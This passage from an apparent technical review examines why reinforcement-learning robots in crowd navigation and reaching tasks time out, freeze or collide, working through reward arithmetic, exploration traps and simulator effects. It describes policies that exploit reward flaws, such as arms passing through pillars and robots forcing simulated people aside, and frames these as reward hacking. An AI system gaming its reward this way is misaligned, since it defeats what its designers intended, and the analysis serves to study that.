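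*TASC* combines the two approaches to timeouts. The robot loses 50 points when time runs out, but the learning program also adds the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed. If that estimate is high, the effective penalty is smaller than the table of endings shows.

### Do larger penalties lead to more timeouts?

The calculations predict that a robot will time out more often as penalties grow, and that penalties for getting close to people will have a stronger effect than penalties for collisions. Few experiments have varied one penalty while keeping everything else the same.

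*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* warns that large collision penalties can encourage freezing. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) provides a test of this in a different task, where a simulated robot arm reaches for targets behind two pillars that drift unpredictably by up to 15 millimetres. Touching a pillar does not end the episode but incurs a penalty at every step. In one experiment, the researchers raised this penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10.

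The arm still reached its target safely in 92.5% of episodes at the lowest penalty, 94.8% at the middle one and 90.2% at the highest. This fits the formula, because a safe route existed and the reward also subtracted the distance to the target at every step, so staying away lowered the reward. There was still a small shift towards timeouts. Collisions fell from 6.5% to 1.0% between the lowest and highest penalties, so by subtraction, the episodes with neither a collision nor a safe arrival rose from about 1% to about 9%. The highest penalty was tested in only ten training runs, and a single run that failed to learn could account for most of that rise.

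Soualhi and colleagues varied the weight of a personal-space term in simulations with 15 people. As the weight rose, two navigation methods left people more room, but when it became too large, both succeeded less often. The researchers suggest that the robot had become too cautious and was passing up narrow gaps it could have used. That is plausible, but their graphs show success and closeness to people, not timeouts, so some of the added failures could have been collisions.

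At the weight used in the main experiments, the term did no harm. In the scenario where people cross a circle, one method succeeded 87% of the time with the term and 83% without it, and the other 89% and 88%. With the term, both methods timed out 1% of the time. This may be partly because the term penalises the robot for moving into people's space and rewards it for moving out again. When a robot passes through a crowd and comes out on the other side, the reward offsets most of the penalty.

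The most direct evidence comes from Pohland and colleagues, who trained policies with several fixed discomfort distances and compared them in 500 trials among pedestrians whose movements had varying amounts of random noise. The robot collided frequently when the distance was zero, and often timed out when it was above 0.1 metres because it was too cautious. A distance of 0.1 metres worked well as long as the pedestrians were fairly predictable. The researchers plotted only success rates for this comparison and described the type of failure in words, so it is unknown how much timeouts increased.

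We can use their reward to check whether the arithmetic predicts timeouts at these distances. The reward gives 1 for arrival and subtracts, at every quarter-second step, 0.125 for each metre by which a person is inside the discomfort distance. Suppose the robot spends two seconds at half the discomfort distance from one person, and would arrive seven seconds after the encounter starts. The table compares the penalty for the encounter with the value of the arrival at the start of the encounter.

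| Loss of value through discounting | Worth of arrival | Cost at 0.1 m | Cost at 0.2 m | Cost at 0.5 m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| A tenth per second | 0.48 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.228 |
| A tenth per step | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.071 | 0.178 |

In the first two rows, the penalty for one encounter is smaller than the arrival reward, even with a discomfort distance of half a metre. It would take encounters with several people for the penalties to outweigh the reward. In the last row, the penalty for one encounter is less than the arrival is worth at 0.1 metres and more at 0.2 metres, so it begins to exceed that value at about the distance where Pohland and colleagues began to see timeouts. This row matches their description of the algorithm, which applies a discount factor of 0.9 at every step.

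The agreement is suggestive at best. If the encounter lasts one second instead of two, the changeover moves from about 0.15 to 0.24 metres. The calculation also leaves out the risk of collision. With that risk included, at this rate of discounting, the robot would need a success rate of 83% for the reward to favour heading for the goal, even without a personal-space penalty.

Another of their results is harder to explain if the reward alone caused the timeouts. Their best policy used a discomfort distance that depended on how erratically each person moved. This distance was at least 0.2 metres for everyone and reached 0.7 metres for the most erratic people in training. Based on the reward calculation, this should discourage crossing even more than a fixed distance of 0.2 metres does, yet the policy had the highest success rate at every level of unpredictability. In a separate test with up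 to 20 people, it reached the target in 87% of trials and timed out in only 2%.

This robot's training differed in more than the reward. Its pedestrians became gradually more erratic, and its network received an estimate of each person's unpredictability. But its successful crossings would have earned at least as much under a fixed discomfort distance of 0.2 metres or less, because no penalty would have been larger and many would have been smaller. If those crossings earned more than avoiding people under the stricter reward, they would also have done so under the milder one. In that case, a robot that timed out with such a fixed distance earned less than it could have.

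## Why can training settle on avoidance even when reaching the goal pays more?

A robot can learn to avoid people even when crossing among them skilfully would bring more reward. Early in training it moves more or less at random, so the algorithm compares avoidance with attempts that mostly fail. If the robot stops trying to cross before it improves, it never receives the reward for a good attempt.

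### The early-collision trap

Suppose a robot gets 1 for arriving, −0.5 for a collision and 0 for running out of time, without discounting. It can either head for the target or stay out of everyone's way. If a beginner reaches the target in 20% of its attempts and collides in the rest, an attempt has an expected return of

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.2

Avoiding people returns 0, while the robot's attempts to reach the goal currently average less than that. The algorithm therefore makes attempts rarer, which is the right change at the robot's current skill level. At a success rate of 90%, an attempt would return 0.85 on average, but the robot needs practice to get that good, and it is practising less and less.

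A little algebra shows why it can stay there. Let q be the share of episodes in which the robot tries, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. The average return is

J = q · (1.5p − 0.5)

Training improves a policy in small steps, each of which should raise the return. For the beginner, the return changes with q at a rate of 1.5p − 0.5 = −0.2, so q falls. The return changes with p at a rate of 1.5q, which is 0.75 when the robot tries in half of its episodes but only 0.03 when it tries in one out of fifty. The same small improvement at crossing then adds only 1/25 as much to the return. When q reaches 0, the robot is at a local optimum. Trying slightly more often would lower its return, and getting slightly better at crossing would not change it because the robot never tries to cross.

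Occasional random attempts to reach the goal may be too rare to move the robot away from avoidance. Suppose its success rate after n attempts is 0.9 − 0.7e^(−n/1000), which rises from 20% toward 90%. After about 210 attempts, the rate passes one third, and trying begins to earn more reward than avoidance. A robot that tries in half of its episodes gets there in about 420 episodes, but one that tries in 2% of them needs more than 10,000, far more than the 700 for which Sanchez and colleagues trained their robots.

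As Knox and colleagues point out, the same penalty can therefore make avoidance the better choice at one stage of training but not at another. In this example, if a robot succeeds 20% of the time, any collision penalty above 0.25 makes trying to reach the goal worse than avoiding people. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 9.

The example exaggerates the trap by treating avoiding people and crossing a room as separate skills. A robot that dodges pedestrians learns some of what it needs for a crossing, so its chance of success could rise even when it isn't trying to cross. It would still have to attempt some crossings to discover this.

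### The hot stove effect

People and organisations can fall into a similar trap, which Denrell and March (2001) called the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner that repeats whatever has worked will discover when it has overrated an option, because it keeps trying it, but it drops options that it underrates and so doesn't correct those mistakes. Denrell and March showed that this creates a bias against risky or new alternatives, and crossing a crowded room is both risky and new for an untrained robot.

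Bad luck is enough to start avoidance. Suppose the robot succeeds in 40% of its attempts to cross, which gives each attempt an expected reward of 0.1 and makes trying the better option. There is a 36% chance that its next two attempts both end in collisions. A robot that evaluated crossing by those two attempts alone would wrongly stop trying.

Learning algorithms usually keep some randomness, so the robot would probably try again now and then. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if the learner tries a disliked option less often instead of abandoning it. In his example, an option's rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final estimate is −0.141 on average, and 59% of learners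 end up with a negative estimate.

This happens because a good start gets more chances to be corrected than a bad one. After a first average of +1, ten more samples bring the expected estimate down to 1/6, but after a first average of −1, one more sample raises it only to −2/3. The bias grows as payoffs become more variable. Denrell finds the same bias in learners that give recent payoffs more weight, which is closer to how reinforcement learning updates its estimates.

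With enough samples, Denrell's bias disappears, because the option he describes always has the same average payoff. But the value of a robot's attempt depends on how much the robot has practised. An estimate of −0.2 may be accurate for a beginner, and more examples of bad crossings will only confirm it, so the robot also has to get better at crossing.

Denrell and March found that slower, less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes learners stick longer with options that really are bad. A robot that learned this way would collide more often during training.

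### A demonstration on a small island

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed this kind of trap in Island Navigation, a simple grid world. The agent must reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water, which brings a penalty and ends the episode. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, and time runs out after 100 steps. Each episode used one of four versions of the island, chosen at random so that the agent could not just memorise a route.

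The agent learned with DQN, an off-policy algorithm that estimates the return of every available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The agent explored at first, but later it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out, and it did not consistently reach the goal. It had no action for standing still, so moving back and forth was the closest it could get.

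The agent's value estimates help explain this behaviour, as they were low for every square, including those far from the water. A second agent, whose observations also included each square's distance from the nearest water, gave low values only to risky squares and learned to reach the goal. The first agent's network had apparently spread the effect of the penalties over the whole island. In a robot, a few collisions could similarly lower the estimated value of moving near anyone, or of moving at all.

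The reward did not make avoidance the best strategy, because a safe route existed and only reaching the goal earned a positive reward. The evidence that the penalties caused the avoidance is weaker. Information about distance might have helped only because it made the maps easier to learn, and training the first agent with a smaller penalty would have tested the penalties' effect more directly.

Mani and colleagues varied how strict the safety requirement was in another task, in which a simulated hand turns a pen without dropping it. They used constrained policy optimization, which sets a limit on expected failures instead of a penalty for each one. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also turned it less well. At a limit of 0.01, it stopped moving. They describe this as a local optimum, but that limit allows only about one drop in a hundred episodes, and keeping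 still may have been the only way to meet it that the hand could realistically learn.

They attribute both results partly to "primacy bias", the lasting influence of early experience on later learning. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) describes it as overfitting to early experience while the stored data keeps growing. In *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, Falzari and Sabatelli (2025) studied it in simulated control tasks and found that it affects the actor and the critic differently. The bias gets worse when the algorithm makes more updates for each new step of experience.

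One common treatment is to reset the neural network during training so that it can learn afresh. Mani and colleagues tried this with DQN on the island, but the agent failed far more often during training and did not end up significantly better. That would fit the early-collision trap, since a reset agent is a beginner again and meets the same penalties.

### One successful run out of fifteen

In *Socially Integrated Navigation*, Flögel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a robot to cross a circle while seven people were also crossing it. Many groups, including Chen and colleagues, begin training with demonstrations because learning is unstable without them. Flögel and colleagues instead added a velocity term to the reward, because a robot trained on demonstrations would also pick up the demonstrator's habits.

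The velocity term subtracts 0.052 from the reward at each step for every metre per second by which the robot's speed differs from a reference speed, which can be the robot's own preferred speed or the speed of the people around it. All 15 robots trained with the term learned the task, but only one of the 15 trained without it did. Each robot trained for up to 10 million steps. If the term made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in ten million times.

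The failures are unlikely to be due to too little training. With the velocity term, training converged within about 2 million steps, so the 14 unsuccessful runs had up to five times as long. Flögel and colleagues do not report how these robots failed, so they may have timed out, collided or done some of each.

The robot receives a reward of 4 for reaching the goal and −4 for either colliding or running out of time. Because the reward is discounted by 1% at every 0.2-second step, a late penalty is much milder than an early one. Without discounting, letting time run out would be no better than colliding, so these rewards would give the robot no obvious reason to avoid people.

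The table shows how large the difference could be. Its figures are calculated from the published weights and an assumed time limit, leaving out the progress and personal-space terms. The calculations use a reference speed of one metre per second and three assumed outcomes, in which the robot arrives after 15 seconds, collides after 8 seconds or stands still for a full minute.

| Outcome | Return without the velocity term | Return with it |
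|---|---:|---:|
| Arrival after 15 seconds | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Collision after 8 seconds | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Standing still for 60 seconds | −0.2 | −5.1 |

Without the velocity term, a robot would need to succeed in 54% of its attempts before trying to reach the goal earned more reward than standing still, and a robot early in training would succeed far less often. With the term, standing still earns less than an early collision, so even a clumsy robot does better by moving.

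The progress reward may have made standing still more attractive early in training. It adds 0.1 for each metre the robot moves towards the target and subtracts 0.2 for each metre it moves away. A robot that wanders at random does both about equally, so it loses an average of 0.05 per metre, and the easiest way to improve its score is to stop. The velocity term rules out stopping, and the progress reward then favours moving towards the target over moving in circles.

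The personal-space penalty could also have discouraged the robot from trying to reach the goal. The penalty is 1.1 for each step inside a person's space, averaged over the people nearby. If only one person is nearby and no further scaling applies, the total penalty for four steps, which take less than a second, is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. The robot cannot observe how much space each person wants, which varies from nothing to 0.8 metres in this simulator.

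Robots could still learn the task under this penalty. All 15 with the velocity term did, as did one of the 15 without it. If that one robot earned a higher return than the other 14, they had settled on a worse policy when a better one was available. Flögel and colleagues do not report the returns, so their experiment shows how much one small term can matter, but not which kind of trap it removed.

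The velocity term does not prevent all timeouts. *SINRL*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared a new type of network with the earlier PPO robot, using the same simulator and nearly the same reward. In a scenario with random starts and targets, the earlier robot timed out in 17% of episodes and collided in 2%, even though the researchers tested only the runs that had converged. When they trained it in a circle and tested it in a more orderly version of that scenario, it timed out in 38%.

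In the random scenario, this robot travelled an average of 2.4 times the ideal distance. That suggests it wandered, which the velocity term allows at the right speed. The average may leave out the episodes that timed out, so this is not certain.

The better of the two new networks never timed out in the circle where it had trained, while the earlier robot timed out in 7% of episodes there. Both used PPO and the same kind of reward. But the researchers had searched for good settings for the new network, so its design may not be the only reason it did better.

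### How DDPG can get stuck without any penalty

Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, found that training can also get stuck in a simple task with no penalties, obstacles or people. A point starts at position 0 on a line and can move up to 0.1 to the left or right at each step. Any move to the left of 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the point hasn't done this after 50 steps, it earns nothing.

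Almost any exploration should solve this task. In the main version of the experiment, the algorithm replaced the actor's choice with a random action 10% of the time, so the point had at least a 5% chance of earning the reward on the first step of every episode. Yet about 1% of the runs failed after 100,000 steps. In all the failed runs, the actor had learned to move right as fast as possible from every position.

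The failure has three stages. In the first, DDPG adjusts both networks before the point has found any reward. The critic's early estimates are meaningless, but the actor still shifts towards whichever actions have the highest estimates. It soon reaches one extreme, and about half the time the point then always moves right.

Next, the critic learns the value of this bad policy. For an action a in position s, which leads to position s′, its target is

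r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the immediate reward, π(s′) is the action that the actor would take next, and Q is the critic's estimate of the return. Since the actor would always move right and never earn anything, the second part is zero. The critic therefore gives a value of 1 to actions that cross the line immediately and 0 to all others. It gives no credit for moving closer to the line.

Finally, the actor stops changing. DDPG adjusts the actor according to the slope of the critic's estimate at the actor's current action. At the extreme right, that estimate is flat, so DDPG leaves the actor unchanged. The critic already matches its targets, so it stops changing too.

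Random moves still find the reward, but these successes no longer improve the actor. The actor's update uses the positions from stored experience, but not the actions the point took there or the rewards that followed. Those actions and rewards can affect the actor only through the critic's slope, which is zero.

DDPG always learned the task when the point found the reward within the first 50 steps, but the success rate was 87% when it had not found the reward in the first 1,600 steps. Matheron and colleagues also tried replacing the exploring policy with a perfect one after 20,000 steps, so that DDPG received ideal experience from then on, but the stuck runs did not recover.

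In theory, the problem should be much more common, since the actor drifts to the right in half of all runs. Matheron and colleagues explain that neural networks usually prevent the problem by smoothing out the critic's sudden jump from 0 to 1, which creates a gentle slope that leads the actor back towards the reward. Sometimes the smoothing instead creates a dip between the actor and the reward, which keeps the actor where it is.

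A robot could get stuck in a similar way if its actor always turned away from the crowd. The critic might assign a high value to the last step onto the target, but it would assign no extra value to approaching the target if the actor would turn back at the next step. This requires sparse rewards, meaning that most steps give no reward. Rewarding progress would let the critic assign a higher value to steps toward the target.

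The reward in OpenSocInt has terms for every step, so the exact deadlock probably did not occur there. But training may still have favored avoidance. If the social penalty outweighed the goal-direction term near people, small policy changes that moved the robot away from them would have increased the reward.

### What could separate the four algorithms?

In the OpenSocInt experiment, A2C and DDPG mostly timed out, TD3 was unreliable and SAC reached the target. Sanchez and colleagues did not test why the algorithms differed or report the settings for exploration, discounting or updates. Explanations are therefore conjectures, although other experiments make some of them less likely.

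A2C may have performed worse because it learns from each step once and then discards it. If an untrained agent reaches the target once in 50 episodes, it will do so only about 14 times in 700. An off-policy algorithm with the settings that Matheron and colleagues used would learn from each stored step about 100 times on average, so rare successes could have much more influence.

An episode that times out also produces more experience than one that ends in a collision. If half of the episodes end in a collision at step 20 and half in a timeout at step 200, 91% of all steps come from the timeouts. An algorithm that learns only from its latest steps would soon be training on little besides avoidance.

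But storing experience does not guarantee success. DDPG and the DQN agent on the island both store it, and both mostly timed out. PPO discards experience, but in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* it did not settle on avoidance, even though the reward encouraged the robot to stop and wait when a person was close. The simulator can run thousands of copies of the task in parallel, which may help because each new batch is then likely to contain some successful attempts.

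SAC did best, although primacy bias would suggest the opposite ranking. Algorithms that store early collisions and learn from them repeatedly, as SAC does, should be more vulnerable than A2C. However, early collisions can still affect A2C's policy after it has discarded the experience.

Differences in exploration could also explain part of the ranking. DDPG and TD3 usually explore by adding random noise to the actor's chosen action, which may not take a robot far. Suppose a robot that has learned to avoid people stays roughly in place, and noise of about 0.5 metres per second changes its velocity independently every quarter of a second. Most of these movements cancel out, so after 14 seconds the robot has typically moved only about a metre towards or away from a target 14 metres away.

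SAC uses a random policy and gives extra reward for varied actions, which could keep the robot trying different behaviours for longer before it settles on one. Matheron and colleagues found that SAC solved their one-dimensional task almost immediately, and they attribute this to the way it uses random actions in its updates. They expect TD3 to have the same weakness as DDPG because it updates its actor in the same way. Their explanation therefore fits SAC's lead over TD3 and DDPG, but it doesn't explain TD3's lead over DDPG.

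A2C's policy is also random, and many versions of the algorithm add a bonus for varied actions. How much the bonus helps depends on the size of the other rewards. A bonus that matters when arrival is worth 1 may have almost no effect when arrival is worth 500, as in OpenSocInt. Without the settings, we can't tell whether A2C had such a bonus or whether it was large enough.

Differences between their critics may explain why TD3 reached the target more often than DDPG. TD3 uses the lower of two value estimates, which should make it more pessimistic about crossing a room. But DDPG may have overestimated the value of avoidance, and using the lower estimate may have prevented that error in TD3. Comparing the critics' estimates with the returns the robots actually received would test this.

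The number of updates may also matter. Off-policy algorithms often update after every step, while A2C collects a batch of steps before each update. Even with the velocity term, PPO took about 13 times as many steps to converge in Flögel and colleagues' experiments as the OpenSocInt robots could have had with a 200-step limit. A2C may have learned to avoid collisions first and needed more time to learn to reach the target. Its timeout rate had already approached 100%, but it might have fallen with more training.

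The algorithms may not have had the same actions available. According to the front page of the code by Sanchez and colleagues, the networks' outputs depend on whether the robot chooses from a fixed list of actions or a continuous range. DDPG and TD3 need a continuous range, but A2C can use either, and the researchers don't say which it used.

Researchers could also test whether a failure to explore was the problem by starting A2C with the policy that SAC had learned and continuing training under the same reward. If the robot kept reaching the target, A2C had probably failed originally because it could not find such a policy from an untrained one. If the robot gradually went back to timing out, the problem would lie in the reward, the discounting or A2C's updates.

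Comparisons on other tasks don't produce a consistent ranking either. In *PPO vs. SAC*, the study of a two-armed space robot, PPO did far worse than SAC. The robot trained with PPO hovered a few centimetres from its targets and collected the reward for being close, without attempting the precise final move. Its episodes lasted 569 steps, compared with 347 for SAC. The researchers call this a local optimum too, but here a steady reward, rather than penalties, seems to have kept the robot from finishing.

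*Autonomous Navigation of 4WIS4WID Agricultural Field Mobile Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared PPO, SAC, A2C and TD3 on a robot navigating along several rows of crops. After more than a million training steps, PPO did best, averaging fewer than 100 steps per episode. A2C and TD3 did worst, and SAC also had long episodes and inconsistent rewards. A2C can thus be slow to finish a task even when the obstacles are plants, so the phrase "people-avoiding" may overstate how much its timeouts in OpenSocInt had to do with people.

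## Why do other policies collide, push people aside or move almost at random?

A robot that only avoids people does not harm them, but other policies trained for the same task hit people, push them aside or respond little to their surroundings. This can happen because the reward penalizes collisions too little, the simulated people give way too readily, the robot's input is hard to use, or people behave differently from those in training.

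### When an early crash costs less than carrying on

A collision ends the episode, and any step penalties stop with it. Under the weights that Sanchez and colleagues used, with 5 points lost per step, no discounting and no other terms, a robot that avoids people for 200 steps loses 1,000 points, but one that collides immediately loses only 500. A collision loses fewer points than a timeout whenever it comes at least 100 steps before the limit, which can't happen if the limit is 100 steps or fewer.

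Reaching the target returns much more than either, so crashing is the better option only for a robot that can't yet get there. But the step penalty can lower a robot's return even as its skills improve. Suppose a robot that used to collide at step 20 learns to dodge people and lasts until step 80. Its return falls from −595 to −895, although it has learned a skill it needs to cross. Until it also learns to reach the target, it can raise its return by crashing sooner.

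Discounting can remove this incentive. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the robot loses fewer points by avoiding people than by colliding immediately. At 0.995, it loses 633 points over the 200 steps of avoidance, which is more than it would lose in an immediate collision. The two penalties are equal at a factor of about 0.992.

None of the four algorithms in OpenSocInt settled on crashing. A2C timed out instead, which is weak evidence that the step limit was short, the discounting was strong or the robot earned points for each step.

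The closest measured case is the robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* that reaches for targets behind two pillars. In preliminary runs, touching a pillar ended the episode. Without a penalty for coming close to the pillars, the arm's collision rate rose to 100% during training.

The published weights may explain why. An arm loses 0.2 points for touching a pillar, and at every step it loses 0.05 plus the remaining distance to the target in metres. An arm that stays 0.3 metres from its target for all 100 steps loses 35 points, while one that hits a pillar on the tenth step, ending the episode, loses about 3.7. Arriving safely would score better than either, because it ends the step penalties and earns a bonus of 5, so the researcher seems right to call these runs a failure to learn. Repeating them with a smaller step penalty would show whether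 that penalty was responsible. The researcher instead let episodes continue after a collision.

### When simulated people get out of the way

Sanchez and colleagues made their simulated people ignore the robot because it had learned to push them aside, though they don't report how often it did this. If the social force model also makes people back away from the robot, the robot can clear a path by driving at them.

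A typical reward does nothing to discourage a robot from making people step aside. The collision and personal-space penalties depend on the gap between the robot and a person, regardless of which of them created it. In the example of the five walkers, a straight crossing returns about 0.23 and a detour that takes two seconds longer returns 0.19. If everyone steps aside before the robot enters their personal space, the straight route incurs no penalty and earns the higher return. The robot would also score very well on the usual measures, with a high success rate, few collisions and a short crossing time.

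A larger collision penalty would not stop a robot from pushing people aside, because people prevent the collisions by yielding. In *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020) penalized a collision with 20 points and rewarded reaching the goal with 10. They still made the robot invisible to the simulated people so that it could not learn "an extremely aggressive policy" of forcing everyone to yield.

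A robot that is invisible to the people around it has to do all the avoiding itself, so it learns to keep out of everyone's way but never learns that a person might make room. Liu and colleagues point out that the robot's social awareness is also difficult to measure when people don't react to it.

Van Der Meer and colleagues made their trained robots visible for testing, so the people in the tests avoided the robots too. Every failure in their comparison of the policies was a timeout rather than a collision. Robots that had learned to do all the avoiding would be expected to produce this result, but the people's avoidance may also have prevented collisions. The tests therefore don't show how safe these robots would be among people looking at their phones.

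The same tests included a "blind" robot that drove straight to its target at constant speed. It succeeded less often than the trained robots, and its success rate dropped as the crowd grew, so people did not always step aside for it. It did best among people who followed ORCA, the most cooperative of the three models. Van Der Meer and colleagues warn that tests with ORCA may reveal little about how a robot would do in a real crowd.

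Using recordings of real pedestrians avoids the choice between these models, but creates another problem. *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021) moved simulated people according to recordings from a university campus and a pavement. In each episode, the robot replaced one person and had the same destination. The recorded people do not react to the robot, so it cannot push them aside. However, they may have stepped aside for the person it replaced, and they will repeat those movements wherever the robot is. The robot benefits from these movements if it follows the missing person's path, but nobody responds to it if it takes another route.

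### When the robot can't make sense of its input

Some neural networks need a fixed number of inputs, but the number of people in a crowd varies. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* handles this with a list of slots, each of which can hold one person's position and velocity relative to the robot. The nearest person goes in the first slot, the next nearest in the second, and so on. Only a limited number of slots can be filled, and the rest contain a constant value that means "far away".

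The researchers trained robots with 11 to 16 people in an arena of only 3 by 3 metres. They compared this design with versions that left out the sorting, the cap or both. The table shows how often the robots reached their goal without touching anyone, averaged over five runs of 100 episodes each.

| People in the arena | Sorted, with cap | Sorted, no cap | Unsorted, with cap | Unsorted, no cap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
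| 11 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| 15 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 17 | 94.0% | 25.4% | 24.4% | 7.0% |
| 21 | 86.4% | 2.0% | 14.8% | 1.0% |

When the list of people wasn't sorted, the robots did badly even with crowd sizes they had trained with. The researchers think this happened because the meaning of each slot kept changing. A network can learn to give the most weight to the first few slots of a sorted list, but in an unsorted list, any slot might contain the person about to cross the robot's path. The input also included the distances to the nearest few people, so a robot with an unsorted list could tell that someone was close, but it had to search the slots to find out where.

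Leaving out the cap caused no problems until the crowd was larger than in training. The problem then came from normalization, a standard step that rescales each input according to how much it has varied so far. During training, the seventeenth slot always held the same constant, so its spread was almost zero, and dividing by that spread turned even a small change into a huge one. When a seventeenth person arrived, the network received values unlike any in its training.

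The two sorted versions have identical results at 11 and 15 people, including the variation between runs, so they probably learned the same behaviour. With 17 people, only one of the slots in use was never used in training, yet the success rate is 69 percentage points lower without the cap. The results with 17 people also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points across the five runs.

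These figures don't show how the robots failed. A robot could reach its goal after bumping into someone, which the researchers count as an unsafe success, or it could run out of time. A robot with a safe success rate of 2% might still have reached its goal quite often.

Imprecise measurements seem to do much less damage than a change in what the inputs mean. Van Der Meer and colleagues added random errors, with a standard deviation of up to 30% of the true value, to the positions and velocities of 15 people. Robots trained without these errors still succeeded very often, but they took longer and moved less smoothly.

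TD3's movements in OpenSocInt looked "almost random", possibly because TD3 coped less well than SAC with learning to interpret the occupancy grid and learning to move at the same time. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the grid must have contained enough information, because SAC learned the task from it. In a separate experiment, Sanchez and colleagues pretrained the part of the network that processes the grid, using data from a robot that wandered at random. This gave the robot a clear head start. Robots without this pretraining eventually did just as well, but their results varied more during training.

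### When people behave differently from those in training

SARL, the method Chen and colleagues developed, reached the target every time among the kind of people it had trained with. Pohland and colleagues tested it in 100 scenarios with up to 20 people. Some followed ORCA, as in training, some used a learned collision-avoidance policy, and some walked straight ahead without avoiding anyone. The researchers then added three changes to SARL, one after another.

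| Policy | Success | Timeout | Collision | Total collisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original SARL | 74% | 0% | 26% | 153 |
| Erratic people in training | 85% | 2% | 13% | 39 |
| Also an estimate of each person's unpredictability | 75% | 5% | 20% | 84 |
| Also more distance from unpredictable people | 87% | 2% | 11% | 28 |

To make the people in training erratic, Pohland and colleagues mixed random movement into ORCA:

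velocity = (1 − ρ) · ORCA velocity + ρ · random velocity

The value of ρ differed from person to person, and its maximum rose in stages to 0.5. Nobody in the 100 test scenarios moved like this, but the training still halved the share of scenarios with a collision. The robot had apparently learned not to rely on people behaving exactly as ORCA predicts.

After watching some of the trials, the researchers judged that this robot was overly cautious, even towards predictable people. On average, it was barely slower than the original, taking 1.41 times the fastest possible time compared with 1.40. The gap was larger in the slowest tenth of trials, where it took 2.11 times the fastest time, compared with 1.92 for the original and 1.77 for the policy with all three changes. It timed out in only 2% of trials, so it still behaved very differently from a people-avoiding policy.

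Giving the robot an estimate of each person's unpredictability worsened its performance unless the reward also changed. Pohland and colleagues suggest that the network had learned patterns specific to the artificial noise. Another possible reason is that the part of the network that valued each situation received the true value of ρ during training but only estimates in the tests. If those estimates were poor for the new kinds of people, the robot would have acted on misleading information.

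The final policy collided in 11% of its 100 scenarios and the original in 26%, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons. The last two changes account for only the drop from 13% to 11%, which could easily be chance. The better evidence for them is the time saved in difficult trials and the fall in the share of time the robot spent in people's personal space, from 13.5% to 10.8%.

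Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, found a similar problem. They trained SARL with five people who followed ORCA, then tested it with 10 to 20 people, some of whom followed the social force model. It collided in 17% of 200 episodes. When they trained it in two stages, with different layouts and eventually people following both models, it collided in 4% and timed out in 1%.

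In one scene, the original policy gave a high value to driving at full speed through a dense part of the crowd, and it hit someone three seconds later. The policy with more varied training valued a wider range of movements and steered towards an area that was about to clear.

Varied layouts alone had a mixed effect. When all the people in training followed ORCA, the two-stage training reduced SARL's collisions from 17% to 7%, but timeouts rose from zero to 13%. The robot therefore reached its target in 80% of episodes, down from 83%.

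The tests changed the size of the crowd as well as its behaviour, which complicates the comparison. Sigal and colleagues also tested LSTM-RL, which reads a list of people in order of distance. It collided in 38% of episodes after the original training, and they concluded that ordering people by distance doesn't work well in harder settings. But in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, a version of LSTM-RL with a sorted list had 91% safe success with 11 people and 75% with 21. That version had trained with 11 to 16 people, while Sigal and colleagues' version had trained with five. Too little practice with large crowds seems a likelier explanation for the collisions than the ordering.

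Robots don't always collide with people who move differently from those in training. Van Der Meer and colleagues tested SARL with each of their three models of human movement, and it succeeded almost every time. The model used in training made more difference to how the robot moved. But their tests were easier than the training in one important way, because people avoided the robot only in the tests. In the tests by Pohland and colleagues, some of the people avoided nobody.

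### The same collision for different reasons

The robot arm can collide for a different reason, even with the same pillars and nearly the same reward. In the main experiments, an arm that touched a pillar could pass through it, losing 0.2 points per step. The arm can move about 50 millimetres per step, so it can cross a pillar 60 millimetres wide in one or two steps and lose 0.2 to 0.4 points. It loses 0.25 points for each extra step of a detour if the target is 20 centimetres away. Under this reward, going through the pillar can therefore lose fewer points than going around it. Without a penalty for coming close, 9 of 30 trained arms still hit a pillar in some of their final tests.

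In the preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode. The arm never learned the task and hit a pillar every time, even though arriving safely would have earned a higher reward.

Other collisions happened only because the pillars were made wider after training. When *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* increased the pillars' radius from 30 to 55 millimetres, the collision rate of arms trained without the proximity penalty rose to 90%. These arms had learned to pass within about 10 millimetres of a pillar's surface, which was enough in training. They couldn't observe the pillars, so they followed the same paths and hit the wider ones. Arms trained with the proximity penalty had learned to stay 48 millimetres away and collided in less than 6% of episodes at every pillar size.

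Making the collision penalty 50 times as large nearly eliminated collisions with the original pillars but helped much less with the widest ones, where safe arrivals rose only from 9.5% to 18%.

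## Is this reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation or a failure to learn?

The robot arm's collisions seemed to come from the reward in one version of its task and from incomplete learning in the other. Timeouts among people could also have either cause. AI safety research offers three explanations for unwanted behaviour. In reward hacking, the policy exploits a flaw in the reward. In goal misgeneralisation, it competently pursues a different goal once conditions change. In a failure to learn, training misses a policy that would have scored better. It matters which explanation applies, because a stronger algorithm may fix a failure to learn, but under a flawed reward it may only find the unwanted behaviour more reliably.

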